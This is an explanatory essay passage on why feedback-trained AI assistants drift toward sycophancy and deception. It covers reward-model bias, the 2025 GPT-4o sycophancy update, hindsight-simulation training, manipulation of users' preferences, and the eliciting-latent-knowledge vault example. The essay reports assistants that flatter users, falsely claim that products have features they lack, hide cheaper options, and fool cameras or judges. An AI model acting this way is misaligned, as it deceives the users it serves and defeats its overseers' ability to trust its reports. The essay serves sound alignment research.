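Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, sampling more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made the final answer more sycophantic, while on the rest it made the answer less sycophantic. Preference training can therefore also reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward model favours.

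The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would cancel the advantage exactly. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising above the original model's level. In practice, the penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and training may exploit that program's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties against endorsement, and the results varied between training runs, but they didn't test this version.

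Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because raters may favour what they already believe. They didn't test this, but people who click a thumbs-up button in a chat are rating answers to their own questions.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

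The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

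OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no figures for how much each change contributed. The ratings probably played a part, but the case doesn't show that they would have caused the problem alone. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings came from real people, so the episode makes the simulated experiments more credible, but it provides no evidence that GPT-4o targeted vulnerable users.

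The checks before release failed in much the same way as the benchmarks in the experiments. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The user trial couldn't have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured approval, which sycophantic models are good at winning.

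OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to a rating given after the consequences are known. The April update was sycophantic enough for the company to notice within days. A model that targeted only certain users would be much harder to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a model that exploited only 2% of them would have affected 10 million people while behaving normally with nearly everyone who tested it.

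## Judging answers by what later happens to the user

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That requires collecting feedback later, because someone who rates advice at the end of a chat has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model simulate what the person does with the advice and what happens next, and only then collected feedback.

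### Buying a television

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that plays 3D films. Option A costs $1,807, option B $1,475 and option C $953. The customer can see only the prices, but the assistant can see that A and B play 3D films and that C's description doesn't mention 3D.

An assistant trained on immediate feedback said that all three could play 3D films, and the customer chose C. An assistant trained with hindsight said that C's 3D capability wasn't specified, and the customer chose B. Suppose that C turns out not to play 3D films. The ratings below are invented, on a scale where 1 means misleading and 5 means accurate and very helpful:

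| Assistant's answer | Purchase | Rating after the chat | Rating after trying a 3D film | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three play 3D films | C | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| C's description doesn't say | B | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The last column uses the researchers' scoring rule. A purchase without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying A would score 1,475/1,807, or 0.82.

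Training works as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks with the assistants of two stores and decides what to buy from each.
2. A model simulates the outcome of each decision, such as whether the television plays 3D films.
3. The customer says which store's service was better, now knowing the outcomes.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to write replies like the preferred store's.

Ordinary feedback skips the second step.

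### Why the delay should help

Let $d$ be the user's decision after reply $a$, and $U(o)$ how well an outcome $o$ serves the user. In simplified form, feedback before and after the outcome estimates

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim b_a(\cdot \mid d)}\big[U(o)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim w(\cdot \mid d)}\big[U(o)\big],$$

where $b_a$ is what the user expects after reading the reply and $w$ is the simulator's forecast. A false claim about option C raises the foresight value by changing $b_a$. It can't change $w$ if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so a reply can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a decision with a better simulated outcome. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that people's feedback already reflects the outcomes they expect. In the shop,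 those expectations came from the assistant.

Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to a judgment of all the consequences. If each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before and the simulation covers $N$ steps, the consequences it omits account for at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two conversations. With 50 steps, that limit is 0.5% when $\gamma$ is 0.9 but 60% when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the guarantee is weak for anyone who cares much about the distant future. The proof also assumes that the person sees true outcomes and that their values stay the same.

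### Simulated customers and real ones

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The table shows Llama 2 7B's two scores as the assistant after reinforcement learning. Both run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

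Customers of the assistant trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but their outcomes scored below 0, the score for buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made the assistant modestly useful. The smaller simulator was less accurate but still produced most of the improvement. The same pattern held for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with an assistant based on Llama 3 8B, half with each version. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return it, which gave the regret rate.

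| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

People could hardly tell the two assistants apart until they knew the outcome. This is strong evidence for judging answers in hindsight in a simple case, where each product had one clear requirement and the researchers could tell buyers the truth. The buyers weren't spending their own money, and the study didn't follow them after the session.

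A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate satisfaction changed Llama 3 8B. When the cheapest product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting what it believed, rather than become much more confused about the products.

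### Wrong, late and missing outcomes

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do limited harm because the assistant's words can't influence them. That removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the assistant still influences the user's decision. If the simulator is too optimistic about cafés, advising the woman who wants to put her savings into one to sign the lease will lead to a simulated success and a grateful rating. An assistant could learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates, just as assistants learn the habits of simulated users. Shopping is easier to simulate accurately because a table already lists each product's features, while no such table exists for cafés.

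Other harms appear only after the simulation ends. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates further ahead. Its program has a model list events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, each with a likelihood, a time frame and a severity. The program then picks out the groups most affected, generates their concerns and revises the advice. With Vicuna as the assistant, a judge preferred the revised answers to those of three other methods in 92% to 95% of cases on one safety benchmark, and in 52% to 61% on another. The tests measured how safe the answers seemed to the judge, so they don't show whether the predicted events would happen.

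Users never notice some harms. Liang and colleagues report such a failure in their own method. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost $950 and option B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only A had them, so the customer bought A. The racks worked, so the customer had no reason to complain, despite paying $180 more than necessary. In this version of the method, hindsight covered only the product the customer bought, so training did little to discourage hiding a better one. Simulating the outcomes of the other options would expose this omission, but most real decisions have an open-ended list of alternatives.

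### When the assistant changes the judge

A deceived customer still wants 3D films, so the truth about the television is enough to correct the rating. Hindsight is less helpful if the assistant has changed what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People's preferences change, and an AI system can influence how.
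2. To score the system's behaviour, a developer has to use some version of a person's preferences, such as those from before or after the influence.
3. These versions can disagree about what the system should have done.
4. If the score depends on preferences the system can change, it can sometimes score higher by making the person easier to please.
5. Choosing a version therefore means deciding which influence is acceptable, and the preferences alone don't settle that.

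In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. The original Bob values each showing at −100, and the changed Bob values it at +100. Suppose that showing nothing scores 0 and the system shows him a conspiracy theory on three days in a row:

| Preferences that count | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's before the first day | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
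| Bob's at the start of each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's after the last day | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

A hindsight rating uses Bob's final preferences, and it gives manipulation the highest score of the three. Simulating the future more accurately wouldn't help, because the changed Bob really would approve.

One response is to use the preferences Bob had at the start. That protects him here, but if he had been a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would steer him back to those beliefs whenever he had doubts. Original preferences can also be mistaken. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so a system that served his original ambition would keep him miserable.

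A formula also can't simply forbid influence, since teachers and therapists change people's preferences for the better. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards harmful influence in some cases or is too cautious. Their own proposal allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case prevents the system from ever acting.

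These examples are small and invented, so they prove only that each objective can fail, not that it often will. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. But the problem also appears in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined some in which users had acted on false beliefs that an assistant had validated, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still expressed the belief afterwards and voiced no regret, though they may have had regrets that they never typed into the chat. Some people who had sent assistant-written messages to someone close to them did express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Hindsight ratings would probably have caught some of the bad messages but rewarded many of the answers that encouraged false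 beliefs.

### The diamond and the camera

Even a judge whose values never change can be wrong about the facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers complicated plans for operating the vault and predicts what the camera will show after each one. People watch the predicted videos and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some plans might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture.

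To predict that picture, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on cases that people can confidently judge, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases that would fool people.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor knows into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They differ only when the video is misleading:

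| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can't include the last case with a correct label, because a person who labels it from the video will say that the diamond is there. Let $T(x)$ be the direct translator's answer in case $x$ and $H(x)$ the human simulator's. If the two agree on every case in the training data $D$, they also have the same loss:

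$$T(x) = H(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in D \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_D(T) = L_D(H).$$

Nothing in the data favours honesty. A single labelling mistake would favour the human simulator, because it would predict the mistake.

A model that is good at simulating users already has much of the ability required to be a human simulator, which gives the answer a careful person would reach from the available evidence. This failure is also harder to notice than sycophancy, in which the assistant may repeat something an expert would recognize as false.

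### Attempts at a solution

Christiano and colleagues first consider training the reporter on better data. For example, someone could secretly tamper with the camera, then label the case correctly. A reporter that only simulates an ordinary viewer would get this case wrong. One that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of might get it right, but still miss tricks that no person would understand. AI assistants could teach people more, but the predictor might keep learning faster than people do.

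In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but had a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One approach was to reward reporters whose answers vary even when the picture stays the same, as a direct translator's would. A dishonest reporter could pass by varying its answers at random. The center rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, so some of the rejected ideas could still work in practice.

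Later work has looked more at what happens inside models. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in place from those in which someone tampers with the cameras. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes experiments in which linear probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. Its own method trains a second persona, which has access to the same internal states, to report the information they contain.

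*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what feedback on answers can guarantee for systems that act optimally for their goal in every situation. If the judge makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every such system will simulate the judge. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This second result applies only when training doesn't favor some equally capable systems over others. Methods that inspect a model's internals, or that make honesty easier to learn than simulation, could avoid it.

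Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried telling the model how good its judge is. Qwen2.5-7B checked users' answers to one-digit sums, and each training prompt described how readily the judge would reward agreement with a wrong answer. In the test, the prompt described a stricter judge than any in training. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. Only six of the nine training runs worked. Some of the judges in training also rewarded corrections more than false agreement, so training already included examples of honesty being rewarded, which are not available for cases that fool every available judge.

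### A judge who learns more later

Hindsight gives the vault's owner a chance to open the door. Imagine 100 incidents in which the camera shows a diamond. In 90 the diamond is there, in 8 the owner later finds an empty pedestal, and in 2 the thief has left a fake that nobody ever tests. The table shows how many answers from three reporters match each set of labels:

| Reporter | Labels from the video | Labels after opening the vault | The truth |
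|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates someone watching the video | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| Simulates the owner after opening the vault | 92 | 100 | 98 |
| Direct translator | 90 | 98 | 100 |

Waiting is worthwhile, because the reporter that training favours is now right 98 times instead of 90. But that reporter still simulates the owner, and the direct translator still loses 2 points for telling the truth about the fakes. If the developers remove those two incidents from the data, the direct translator and the simulator tie, and training again gives the honest reporter no advantage.

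The assistant that sold the expensive dishwasher benefited from the same gap, since the customer never found out about the cheaper one. Having a jeweller test the diamonds or showing customers every product's features can narrow the gap, but Friedl and colleagues expect that some relevant facts will always be inaccessible. Bob's case is different, because he may know every relevant fact about what the system did and still approve. Checking the facts can't determine which version of Bob should do the rating.
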